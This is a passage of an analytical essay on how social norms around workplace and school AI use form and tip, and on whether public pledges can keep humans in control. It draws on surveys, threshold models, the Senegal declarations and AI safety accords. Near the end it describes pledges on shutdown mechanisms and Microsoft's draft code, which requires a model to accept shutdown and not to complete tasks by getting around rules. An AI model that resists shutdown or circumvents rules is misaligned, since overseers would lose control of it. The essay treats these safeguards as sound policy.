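No one can identify a threshold either. New York officials admitted that they had little hard data on how much AI their schools were using, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026). So they could not have been responding to a known level of use, and researchers can't now check whether there was a threshold. Teacher training roughly doubled in a year, according to RAND, but two surveys are too few to distinguish a steady rise from a sudden one.

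### Imitation, or the same news?

The best evidence for a cascade is that the announcements came close together. Several large districts banned ChatGPT within about two months, and Duolingo's memo came three weeks after Shopify's. When New York confirmed its block, Chalkbeat said other districts might follow. Managers' fear of missing out, which 虎嗅网's survey treats as the most direct cause of the mandates, also depends on what they believe other managers are doing. Social influence may therefore have been strong among a few hundred chief executives even if it hardly mattered among their staff.

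But each cluster also followed a development that reached everyone at once. Every district faced ChatGPT in the same winter, and every software company could see how much better AI had become at writing code by early 2025. To tell imitation from a common cause, researchers would need to know when each superintendent or executive learned of the others' decisions, and how many knew of them and did nothing. The famous memos don't show this, because companies that left their rules alone didn't make the news.

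Much of the apparent shift from banning AI to requiring it comes from comparing different organisations in different years. Hardly any of the organisations in this account went from a ban to a mandate. Samsung, Apple and the banks are known for restricting AI, while Shopify, Duolingo and Microsoft are known for requiring it. New York's schools lifted their ban without making students use ChatGPT, and Ohio State, which does have a requirement, is a university rather than a school district.

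Competition explains some of the mandates. Lütke thought that anyone who opted out would fall behind, and the same pressure led parents to pay more for AI as more teenagers used it. Microsoft and Google had a further reason, because they have spent heavily on AI tools and would struggle to sell customers something their own staff didn't use. That reason doesn't apply to banks or hospitals, which have no AI products to promote.

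Rising AI costs in 2026 provided a rough test of whether companies kept their usage targets mainly because other companies had them. If so, higher costs should have had little effect until many companies dropped the targets together. Instead, several large employers cut back within months while others kept their quotas, which looks more like a response to cost than an escape from a conformity trap. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the companies that cut back may have been watching each other too. Meta's engineers also kept using AI heavily after the company stopped counting tokens, as one would expect if they found it useful regardless of what their colleagues did.

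### Using AI is not letting it decide

The bans of 2023 were new. New York's school ban lasted less than five months, too short for most people to build habits, careers or legal duties around it, and banks could easily drop theirs. A medical board that wanted to end human sign-off would have to deal with licensing rules, malpractice law and doctors who had worked that way throughout their careers. So we can infer very little from the speed of the school reversal about how quickly an entrenched norm would fall.

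The bans rested on an older norm, that students should do their own work. That norm is a better comparison, and it didn't flip. Banks welcomed ChatGPT as something students needed to understand, not as a way to avoid writing essays. Many of the parents who campaigned in 2026 still worried about what children wouldn't learn if software did their work for them.

The mandates also concerned the use of AI as a tool. A Shopify engineer who has to use AI can still reject what it writes, so the norm of human authority could persist under all of these mandates. Quotas might weaken the norm indirectly, because a programmer who needs AI to generate 80% of her code has a reason to accept more of its output and perhaps to read it less carefully. Nobody seems to have measured whether the quotas had this effect.

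New York's 2026 policy is one of the few in this history that directly address whether people or AI should make decisions. According to Hidalgo, teachers can use AI for help with lesson plans, translations and messages, but the city forbids them to use it for grading, for counselling a student in crisis, or for deciding whether a student moves up a year or graduates. The city put a version of the human-authority norm in writing. But when it announced the policy, it hadn't explained how it would enforce the rules, and no one can tell from a grade alone whether the teacher read the essay or pasted it into a chatbot.

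## Does believing that AI is everywhere weaken the norm?

A teacher who can't see whether her colleagues read the essays they grade has to guess, and her guess may depend on headlines about how many people use AI or on colleagues who talk up their own use. If these lead her to think more teachers have stopped reading than really have, she has less reason to keep reading herself. In Bicchieri's terms, her empirical expectations have fallen, even though nobody has changed their behaviour yet.

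### How a mistaken belief can come true

In Granovetter's model, a small mistake can be enough. Take the hospital group in which doctors' thresholds average 25%, with a spread of 10 points. About 1% of the doctors have stopped reading renewals, and the tipping point is 14%. Now suppose that every doctor believes the share who have stopped is *d* points higher than it is. The share in the next round becomes

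*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*) + *d*),

which has the same effect as lowering everyone's threshold by *d*. If *d* is 3, the share who have stopped settles at about 3%. If *d* is 4, nothing holds it back, and everyone eventually stops.

The collapse takes about 16 rounds. In round 10, when 8% of the doctors have stopped reading, telling them the true figure would still save the norm, because 8% is below the tipping point. By round 13 the share is 17%, and telling them would no longer help. At the end, the doctors correctly believe that nearly everyone has stopped reading, so a researcher who arrived then would find no sign that a mistaken belief had caused the collapse.

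This example works only if all the doctors make the same mistake and keep making it. The mistake must also be about reading renewals, but most of what people hear is about using AI.

### How many people use AI at work

Whether AI is everywhere at work depends on what counts as use. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that in August 2026, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% every day. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found that 45% of workers used it at least once a month. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports almost the same share for generative AI in May, using data from a national tracker. The tracker also estimated that generative AI took up only 6.3% of working hours.

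AI use is lower when measured as a share of businesses. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI in the six months to May, and between 20% and 23% expected to be using it within another six months. Large firms are more likely to use it, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that the 18% of firms using AI last winter accounted for 32% of employment.

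Someone who follows the news could easily get a different impression. WHO's *Nearly 90% of Workers Are Using AI at Work* (2026) reports that 41% of 1,000 workers surveyed used AI daily. In the survey behind eWeek's *AI at Work*, 46% relied on it daily and another 13% used it constantly. Sampling could explain these higher figures. Gallup, which randomly samples all employees, finds that 44% use AI daily in technology, compared with 8% to 17% in most industries. A survey that reached mainly office workers would therefore get a much higher figure than Gallup's. A software engineer who assumed the whole country used AI as much as her industry does would overestimate daily use almost threefold.

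Surveys that ask a representative sample of workers to guess how many others use AI are hard to find, so nobody knows how large the typical error is. The Chicago students' guesses were far above their own reported use, but the two figures may not be comparable. Other evidence suggests that people undercount AI use when they look at particular cases.

Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email and to judge its sender. People thought less of senders when they knew that AI had written the message. An uncertain reader's impression should therefore fall between the two extremes:

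*I*<sub>U</sub> = *p*<sub>H</sub>*I*<sub>H</sub> + *p*<sub>AI</sub>*I*<sub>AI</sub>,

where *I*<sub>H</sub> and *I*<sub>AI</sub> are the impressions of a sender known to have written the message and of one known to have used AI, and the *p*s are the chances of each. If those impressions score 8 and 4, a reader who gives the sender 7 is acting as if there were a 25% chance of AI. Readers who received no information about AI formed almost the same impression as those who knew a person had written the message, so they were acting as if the chance were close to zero. Yet 46% of the participants had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks.

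People can evidently know that AI is common without suspecting that AI wrote the message in front of them. A doctor might believe that "doctors these days" let software do everything and still assume that her practice partner reads his renewals. On Bicchieri's account, her belief about him should matter more than her belief about doctors in general, because he belongs to her reference network.

### What executives think their staff want

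Lovich, Meier and Taylor (2025), in *Leaders Assume Employees Are Excited About AI. They're Wrong*, describe a survey of 1,400 American employees. In it, 76% of executives thought staff were enthusiastic about AI, but only 31% of individual contributors (employees who manage nobody) were enthusiastic.

The wording of the question may explain the gap among the Chicago students, but it can't explain the executives' misjudgement, because if only 31% of staff are enthusiastic, the typical employee isn't. A better explanation is that executives mostly talk to other managers, who may be keener. Human Resources Director's *Leaders see AI success, workers see friction* (2026) reports that leaders also rate AI's success much more highly than their staff do, and that the gap nearly doubles in large organisations, where leaders presumably meet a smaller share of the workforce.

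Executives may also generalise from their own experience. Bosses say that AI has shortened their working day, but most ordinary workers disagree (Cawley, 2026, *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day*).

### Enthusiasm for the boss's benefit

Some of what executives hear about AI use is untrue. Visier, a workforce analytics firm, surveyed 1,000 American workers, and 48% admitted exaggerating their AI use or expertise to colleagues or leaders. Visier's head of research said people were more likely to do this if their employer required AI use or seemed to judge them on it (McEachran, *Faking it*, November 2026). Hale reported the same month that workers were showing off their AI use to bosses even when it slowed them down.

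An employee who privately thinks an AI tool wastes her time, but tells her manager she couldn't work without it, is falsifying her preference in AI's favour for the sake of her reputation. Exaggerating expertise is a less clear example, since some of it is ordinary bluffing. Tilo (2026), in *Millions of employees are 'faking it' at work under AI pressure*, describes a survey of the American workforce in which 36% had exaggerated their knowledge, skills or experience of any kind.

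The clearest sign of falsification would be people who praise AI in public but resist it in practice. In GCheck's *Automation Anxiety Report* (2026), 63% of 1,500 workers had exaggerated their AI skills and 81% had done something to discourage or limit AI use at work, so at least 44% had done both. But the 81% may include people who only asked for sensible privacy rules. GCheck also sells checks on job applicants, so it benefits when employers worry about dishonesty.

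*Workers are lying less about AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the share of workers who admitted having pretended in a meeting to know about AI fell from 45.2% to 28.3% in a year, according to WalkMe's annual poll. WalkMe's explanation is that workers "are becoming more comfortable". They may have become more skilled, but half had at some point spent longer getting AI to do a task than it would have taken by hand, while 90% felt confident using it. Some may have come to believe they have the knowledge they used to pretend to have, as the men at Princeton moved towards the enthusiasm for drinking that they wrongly saw in others.

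Workers both exaggerate and hide their AI use. Euronews' *Workers say AI makes them look more skilled than they are* (2026) describes a survey in which 39% had submitted AI-assisted work without saying so. The same worker could boast about AI in a strategy meeting and not mention that she used it to write a report. Her manager would then overestimate how much she likes AI and underestimate how much of the report it wrote.

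Feigned enthusiasm for AI can reinforce itself. Managers who believe it conclude that AI is popular and works well, so they require more of it, which gives staff more reason to exaggerate. If reviewers praise the software to seem modern, their praise also suggests that it doesn't need human review. A manager could then remove human sign-off in the sincere belief that the reviewers had vouched for the system.

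### "No stopping" AI

People who run AI companies often describe its advance as unstoppable. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that AI progress was "inexorable, driven by forces too powerful to stop". OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that "the takeoff has started". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has told workers that they will lose their jobs to people who use AI. TechRadar's *You may lose your job to an engineer who uses AI* quotes a reader making the same point, and says the message some workers hear is "adapt or get left behind".

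Some of the people most worried about AI agree. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind it and now warns that it could wipe out humanity, has said that people won't stop developing it because it is useful for too many things. Journalists use similar language about the workplace. The Tom's Hardware article *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* had the subheading "There's no stopping the growth of AI in the workforce", although that half included people who used it a few times a year.

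Amodei was writing about the underlying technology, and he added that people could still choose its applications and how to introduce them. Huang's warning is about using AI as a tool. Neither claim implies that software will get the final say over prescriptions, but someone who hears only that AI can't be stopped may assume that it will.

The claim that AI is inevitable has so far been accurate as a forecast of use. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* put weekly use at 19% of employees in the spring of 2025, and it was 32% in August 2026. Businesses have also become good at predicting their own use. In late 2025 just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were, according to TechInformed's summary of a government paper. In 2023 they had overestimated growth, though comparisons with earlier years are less reliable because the Census Bureau broadened its question in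 November 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2026). Competition gives firms a reason to keep adopting AI whatever anyone says about the future. On this view, telling staff that AI is coming doesn't coerce them, because it would come anyway.

Unlike rain, the spread of AI depends partly on how many people expect it. Shoshana Zuboff, in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), calls talk of inevitable technology "inevitabilism" and argues that it hides the choices of the companies that profit from it. A hospital manager who thinks that sign-off is doomed has little reason to train new reviewers, and without them it may well end. Schelling's homeowners likewise sold early because of what they expected to happen. Warning people that they will be left behind also threatens them, which a forecast doesn't need to do. People have often held back valuable technologies, and Katja Grace, in *Let's think about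 slowing down AI* (2022), gives examples that include nuclear power and human cloning.

The prediction that people will keep using AI as a tool is well supported, because that use has grown steadily and many people find it helpful. There is much weaker support for predicting that people will delegate decisions to AI, because there is no comparable trend to extend, and laws and professional bodies can still determine the outcome. A confident prediction that doctors will stop approving prescriptions therefore acts mostly as pressure to accept that change, whatever the speaker intends.

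### Telling people that a behaviour is spreading

The psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested how people respond to learning that others break a rule. They left marked pieces of petrified wood along paths in an Arizona national park where visitors kept stealing it. Under a sign warning that many past visitors had taken wood, people stole 7.9% of the pieces. Under a sign that simply asked them not to take any, they stole 1.7%. Visitors could learn from the warning that theft was normal.

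Sparkman and Walton (2017), in *Dynamic Norms Promote Sustainable Behavior, Even if It Is Counternormative*, tested whether people act differently when they learn that a behavior is becoming more common. About 300 customers at a university café read a short statement before ordering lunch. Some read that 30% of Americans try to limit how much meat they eat, and others that 30% had started to do so over the last five years. In the second group 34% ordered a meal without meat, compared with 17% in the first and 21% of those who read about something else. Sparkman and Walton suggest that people conform in advance to the norm they expect. If so, a growing minority can influence people when a stable minority of the same size would not, and talk of AI's inevitability could weaken the norm of human sign-off while nearly everyone still follows it.

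Later results were much weaker. In 2020 Sparkman, Walton and colleagues put similar messages on menus in four field experiments. Orders for vegetarian food rose by between 1 and 2.5 percentage points in three of them, though not all of these increases were statistically significant, and fell in the fourth. Aldoh, Sparks and Harris (2021) found that such messages did not make people in Britain more interested in eating less meat. Mortensen and colleagues (2019) did find that people used less water after learning that a growing minority was saving it. News of a trend can evidently change behaviour, but the doubling in the café is not a reliable guide to the size of the effect.

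Experiments that test the effect of telling people AI is inevitable are hard to find. The American parents who would pay more for AI as more teenagers used it were responding to current use, not to a claim about the future. Researchers could randomly assign hospital managers to read that a tenth of hospitals have dropped human sign-off, that the share has grown to a tenth from almost nothing, or that experts think every hospital will drop it. The managers would then decide whether to renew their own reviewers' contracts. If the third message had the largest effect, the claim of inevitability would be affecting their decisions beyond the effect of adoption figures alone.

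### From use to delegation

Most of the growth in use so far involves people getting help with their own tasks. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, but most report no change in mental effort. Gallup found that only 14% of employees at organisations that have adopted AI strongly agree that it has transformed how work gets done there. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of firms using AI do so in three or fewer business functions. None of these figures measures how often software makes decisions without a person's approval.

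The effect on sign-off of misjudging how many people use AI depends on what people infer from that use. Suppose a doctor thinks that 80% of her colleagues use AI when the true figure is 53%, and assumes that one user in ten signs renewals without reading them. She will estimate that 8% of her colleagues do this, instead of 5.3%. Her 27-point error about use adds less than three points to her estimate, which is not quite enough to cause a collapse in the hospital group. If she assumes that three users in ten sign without reading, the same error adds eight points, which is more than enough. So it may do more good to tell doctors that their colleagues who use AI still read what they sign than to correct their guesses about how many use it.

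Evidence on unchecked work is more relevant to the norm. In a survey by Glean, which sells AI software to businesses, 69% of AI users admitted sending out AI-generated work they hadn't verified, according to BriefGlance's *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2026). Someone who forwards an unchecked meeting summary hasn't let AI decide anything important, and may still be careful with a patient's blood thinners. But a hospital that opened a training session with that figure to shock its doctors into reading more carefully would repeat the mistake of the first sign in the national park.

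## Can public pledges keep humans in charge?

A hospital that wants its doctors to keep reading renewals could ask them to promise to do so in front of one another, much as Chinese families once pledged not to bind their daughters' feet. Such a promise can stabilize a norm by creating common knowledge, making the norm harder to abandon, and turning some people into defenders who will keep to it whatever the others do.

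When 100 doctors make a promise in the same room, the promise becomes common knowledge, as the poll result did in the blue and green experiment, though that result helped to end a norm. A pledge mainly shows doctors what their colleagues think they ought to do. It is weaker evidence of what those colleagues will do when they are busy.

A public pledge can change a firm's choice if breaking it would anger customers. In the earlier example, when nobody minds a missing signature, an insurer gets 8 by delegating alone and 5 if both firms keep sign-off. If it has publicly promised to keep sign-off and would lose 4 in angry customers by breaking its word, delegating alone is worth only 4, so it does better to keep sign-off as long as its rival does. But customers may be more forgiving of the second firm to break its promise. If that firm would lose only 1, it gets 2 by following its rival and 0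 by holding out. The pledge then holds only until one firm breaks it, because the other does better by delegating too.

### Defenders against challengers

In the naming game, a committed minority of about 10% can convert everybody, but only because nobody is equally committed to the old word. Xie, Emenheiser and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of opinions on social networks*, gave the old word committed speakers as well. For a very large population in which anyone can talk to anyone, their equations give these thresholds:

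| Share committed to the old word | Share that must commit to the new word to overturn it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.8% |
| 5% | 11.1% |
| 10% | 12.9% |
| 15% | 15.3% |
| 16.2% | 16.2% |

The researchers also simulated a network of 200 people with about six contacts each. With 10% committed to each word, the old word was still dominant after 2,500 steps. When they raised the share committed to the new word to 12.5%, the new word became dominant within 250 steps.

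If a tenth of the population is committed to defending the old word, the critical mass of challengers rises by only about three percentage points.

Once defenders exceed 16.2%, the tipping point disappears and the new word spreads gradually as the number of challengers grows. With 20% defending the old word, the equations imply that the new one makes up about 16% of what people say when challengers are 10% of the population, 28% when they are 15%, and half when they are 20%. A group of defenders large enough to remove the tipping point could therefore still lose, but everyone would be able to see the change as it happened.

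It also matters who takes the pledge. In Granovetter's model, a group of 100 doctors whose thresholds average 25, with a spread of 12.5, will all eventually stop reading. If 20 doctors picked at random pledged never to stop and kept their word, only about three of the others would stop. If the 20 most devoted readers pledged instead, the other 80 would all still stop, because those 20 would have been the last to stop anyway. Pledges from just the five doctors most tempted to stop would work better than either, because nobody would be left to stop first, but those five are probably the hardest to sign up.

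### I will if enough others do

People who fear being the only ones to keep a promise can make it conditional on others making it too. Suppose ten clinics share a reputation for careful prescribing. A clinic that keeps human sign-off lowers its own payoff by 3 but adds 1 to the payoff of all ten, itself included. If they all keep it, each gets 7. A clinic that drops it alone gets 9, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, and without an agreement all ten drop sign-off and get 0.

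The ten clinics could instead sign a pledge that takes effect only if all of them sign. A clinic that refused would get 0 instead of 9, because its refusal would cancel the pledge for everyone. All ten therefore do better by signing, though a single clinic could still block the pledge. A trigger of five signatures is easier to reach but less fair, because the five signers would get 2 each while the five clinics that stayed out would get 5 each.

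The condition gets clinics to sign, but it doesn't get them to keep the promise. Once all ten have signed, a clinic that secretly stops reading still gets 9. A coordination game needs much less policing. If two insurers have both delegated and would each be better off if both restored sign-off, "I will on 1 March if you will" may be enough, because neither gains by backing out later. So conditional pledges can start cooperation in either game, but they sustain it without enforcement only in a coordination game.

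The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, could take effect only once at least 11 states, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the relevant chemicals, had ratified it. It also penalized countries that stayed out by restricting trade with them. The Free State Project, an American libertarian group, also set a threshold, but no penalty. Its supporters promised to move to New Hampshire within five years of the 20,000th signature, which came in 2016. By 2022 only about 6,000 had moved.

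### What village declarations achieved

The best-studied public pledges to abandon a norm come from Senegal. In July 1997, after taking classes on health and human rights with the non-profit Tostan, women in the village of Malicounda Bambara announced that they would no longer have their daughters cut. The announcement angered some neighbouring communities, and Demba Diawara, a respected imam, told Tostan that a village could not stop alone while its children married into other villages. He went from village to village to talk to relatives, and in February 1998 thirteen villages jointly declared that they would stop. Thousands of communities have since made similar declarations.

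Evaluations found that cutting continued in some villages after they declared an end to it, although supporters have often treated a declaration as the end of the practice. A 2008 evaluation for UNICEF looked at villages that had taken the classes and made declarations about a decade earlier. Around 30% of girls under ten there had undergone cutting, compared with around 69% in villages without the programme. The villages were not a random sample, and those that declared may have been readier to stop from the start.

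In 2012, Rigmor Berg and Eva Denison reviewed the research on programmes against female genital cutting in Africa. They found eight controlled studies, including one of Tostan's work, and judged them all methodologically weak. Most such studies rely on what mothers report. Senegal made cutting a crime in 1999, so a mother whose village had publicly declared that it would stop had two reasons to deny it. The economist Giulia Camilotti linked campaigns in Senegal to cutting at younger ages, when it is easier to hide.

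National surveys show no sudden drop in female genital cutting in Senegal. The share of women aged 15 to 49 who had undergone it was 28% in 2005 and 25% in 2019. This share changes slowly, because many of the women surveyed in 2019 were children before most of the declarations. Still, a nationwide cascade in the early 2000s should have begun to show by 2019.

The evaluations also can't isolate the effect of the pledge. Villages usually made their declarations after long courses and many conversations with relatives elsewhere, either of which might have changed behaviour without a ceremony. Whether or not cutting is a convention of the kind Mackie described, the Senegalese evidence supports combining education with a declaration. It gives little reason to expect much from a declaration that a few leaders sign after one meeting.

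### Who has signed for AI?

Pledges about AI tend to lack the signatures that would matter most. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that development could proceed safely and the public strongly supported it. Signers ranged from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, and their number soon passed 100,000. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. Those who did sign were calling on others to act and did not promise to change anything they did themselves.

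Governments made their pledge next, in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its central line is "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control." Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission had endorsed it by 21 September, and *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries a day later. The Finnish list includes neither the United States nor China, whose companies build the most capable models.

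The following week, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. Google and Meta were then missing from the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron launched on 9 November. The American and Chinese governments were also missing, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

It is hard to tell who signed the Paris Call, or exactly what they signed, because the published versions differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. In the Dutch text and in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety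 and security* (2026), the signers agree on the urgent need for results in "verification", a word missing from the same sentence in the Canadian text. The differences may be innocent, since the statement was still open and changing, according to the Canadian page. But a pledge creates common knowledge only if everyone sees the same list of signers and the same text.

Several company leaders spoke out on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on superintelligence in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, they wrote that they would rather never build it than give up human control, and that every leading lab should be willing to make the same commitment. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved.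 Downes (2026) called this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits" in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for legislation the same day. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", he wrote, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. We would expect this from someone who thinks he is in a prisoner's dilemma. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, offered another explanation, that large labs can afford the fixed costs of regulation and start-ups can't. Both explanations may be true, and a law could restrain all the labs even if some of its supporters also hoped to hurt smaller rivals.

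### What is binding, and what can anyone check?

None of these pledges is legally binding. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the White House accord "morally binding" and that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies agreed to adopt internal controls, hire an independent auditor and set up a board committee to read the audit reports.

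*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump as saying of the companies, "They're going to be policing each other." Six firms can do this more easily than a hundred could, but each needs to see what the others are doing. If the auditors' findings stay with each company's own board, its rivals will learn little from them.

Developers who signed the Paris Call promised to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. They also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which lets them decide that it isn't. An outsider could check whether a company had published an evaluation, but would find it much harder to check whether the shutdown mechanism worked on an unreleased model. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the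 AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that it is possible to constrain AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. The Paris signers have at least named the goal, but they set no deadline for reaching it.

These pledges also concern people's control over AI systems as a whole, such as the ability to switch them off, and barely address who decides in a particular case. A company could keep every promise in the Paris Call and still sell hospitals software that sends prescriptions to the pharmacy without anyone reading them.

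The statements by the United States and China come closer. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That covers one specific act, and probably one that neither government was eager to delegate. In November 2026, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Such an agreement would cover far more, including uses where speed makes delegation tempting. But Voice of America reported that it appeared in no written statement from the talks. "Involved" is also weaker than having the final say, because an officer who switches a system on in the morning is involved in whatever it attacks that afternoon. Neither side can inspect the other's command systems to see which meaning it follows.

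Microsoft's pledge does not depend on other companies signing it. In September 2026, the company published a 37-page draft code of conduct meant to keep its AI under human control and guide its models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called it a constitution of sorts in *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Reuters, 2026). The draft requires a model to accept being shut down and to fail a task if it can only complete it by getting around a rule.

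Once Microsoft releases such a model, outsiders could test these promises by giving it a task it can finish only by breaking a rule. That makes the code easier to check than most of the other pledges. But Microsoft can rewrite its draft, and a model that obeys people perfectly will also obey a manager who tells it to stop asking doctors for approval.

### A promise Google took back

In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone project, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. It deleted the list on 4 February 2025. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. Google withdrew its pledge about weapons but kept one about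 human authority, since its new principles still promised "appropriate human oversight".

Other companies could conclude that Google no longer expected to benefit from restraint, perhaps because it didn't expect rivals to hold back. They could also see that breaking the promise had done Google no obvious commercial harm, although some employees and human rights groups objected. A company that had feared losing 4 by abandoning a similar pledge might now expect to lose 1.

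OpenAI and Meta acted before Google did. OpenAI removed a ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024, and Meta opened its models to American defence agencies that November. Google may have been following them, or all three may have been responding to the same demand from the Pentagon.

The episode probably also made later promises less convincing. On 30 November 2026, Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to ensure that humans always control AI, as VandeHei and Allen reported. He may well mean it, but rivals have seen Google drop a promise when competition increased, which is when they would most need the company to keep its word.

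### Can a vague pledge make a collapse worse?

Google's withdrawal was easy to see because the original promise was specific. But a company that has promised only "appropriate oversight" can cut the time its reviewers spend on each case from five minutes to five seconds without withdrawing its promise.

The main objection to vague pledges is that they hide private defection, which makes the eventual collapse sharper. Suppose every doctor in the hospital group whose tipping point is 14% has signed a pledge of "meaningful oversight". Over several years, a fifth of them quietly stop reading the files, while their colleagues, reassured by the signatures, believe only 1% have. Then a newspaper publishes data on how long each doctor spent on each file. Everyone's estimate jumps from 1% to 20%, and most of the remaining doctors soon stop too. Without the pledge, somebody might have noticed when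 the figure was 5% and reduced the workload.

The reply is that concealment also delays tipping. If doctors had been able to see clearly what their colleagues were doing, the norm would have tipped as soon as 14% had stopped. People who hide a breach also concede that the rule still applies, and a public promise gives others grounds to punish them when the breach is discovered. Even unenforceable promises can change behaviour. Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner found in 1992 that people sharing a common resource in a laboratory did much better once they could talk and make agreements, even though nobody could enforce those agreements. They did best when they could also choose a system of penalties.

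A vague agreement can attract signers who would refuse a strict one, and can then lead to a stricter one. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required no specific cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals, but two and a half years later its members agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which did.

The reply therefore depends on whether anyone uses the time. In early December 2026, eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for oversight, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. That is still early by the standard of the ozone treaties, but AI companies are replacing their models much faster than manufacturers replaced refrigerators, so two and a half years might be too long to wait.

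A hospital could make a better promise without a treaty. It could plant faulty prescription renewals in its doctors' queues and pledge to publish, every quarter, the share the doctors catch. People would notice if it stopped publishing.
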